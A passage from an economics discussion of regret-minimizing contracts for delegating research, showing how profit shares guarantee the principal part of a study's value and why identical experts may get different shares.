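from any available research of value v and cost c, even if the expert prefers to do something else. If the principal knows that useful research costs at most 1% of its value, a 10% share guarantees it 81% of that value. If the research might cost 10% of its value, the best share is about 32% and the guarantee falls to 47%.

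The best contract may give identical experts different shares. Suppose two experts can do the same studies at the same cost, and any set of studies either includes a redundant study or is worthless unless all of it is done. The contract with the least regret gives one expert 40% and the other 20%. This limits regret to 60% of H, compared with 67% if each gets a third. When one study is enough, the larger share can pay for it even if it is expensive, and the firm doesn't have to offer as much to both experts.
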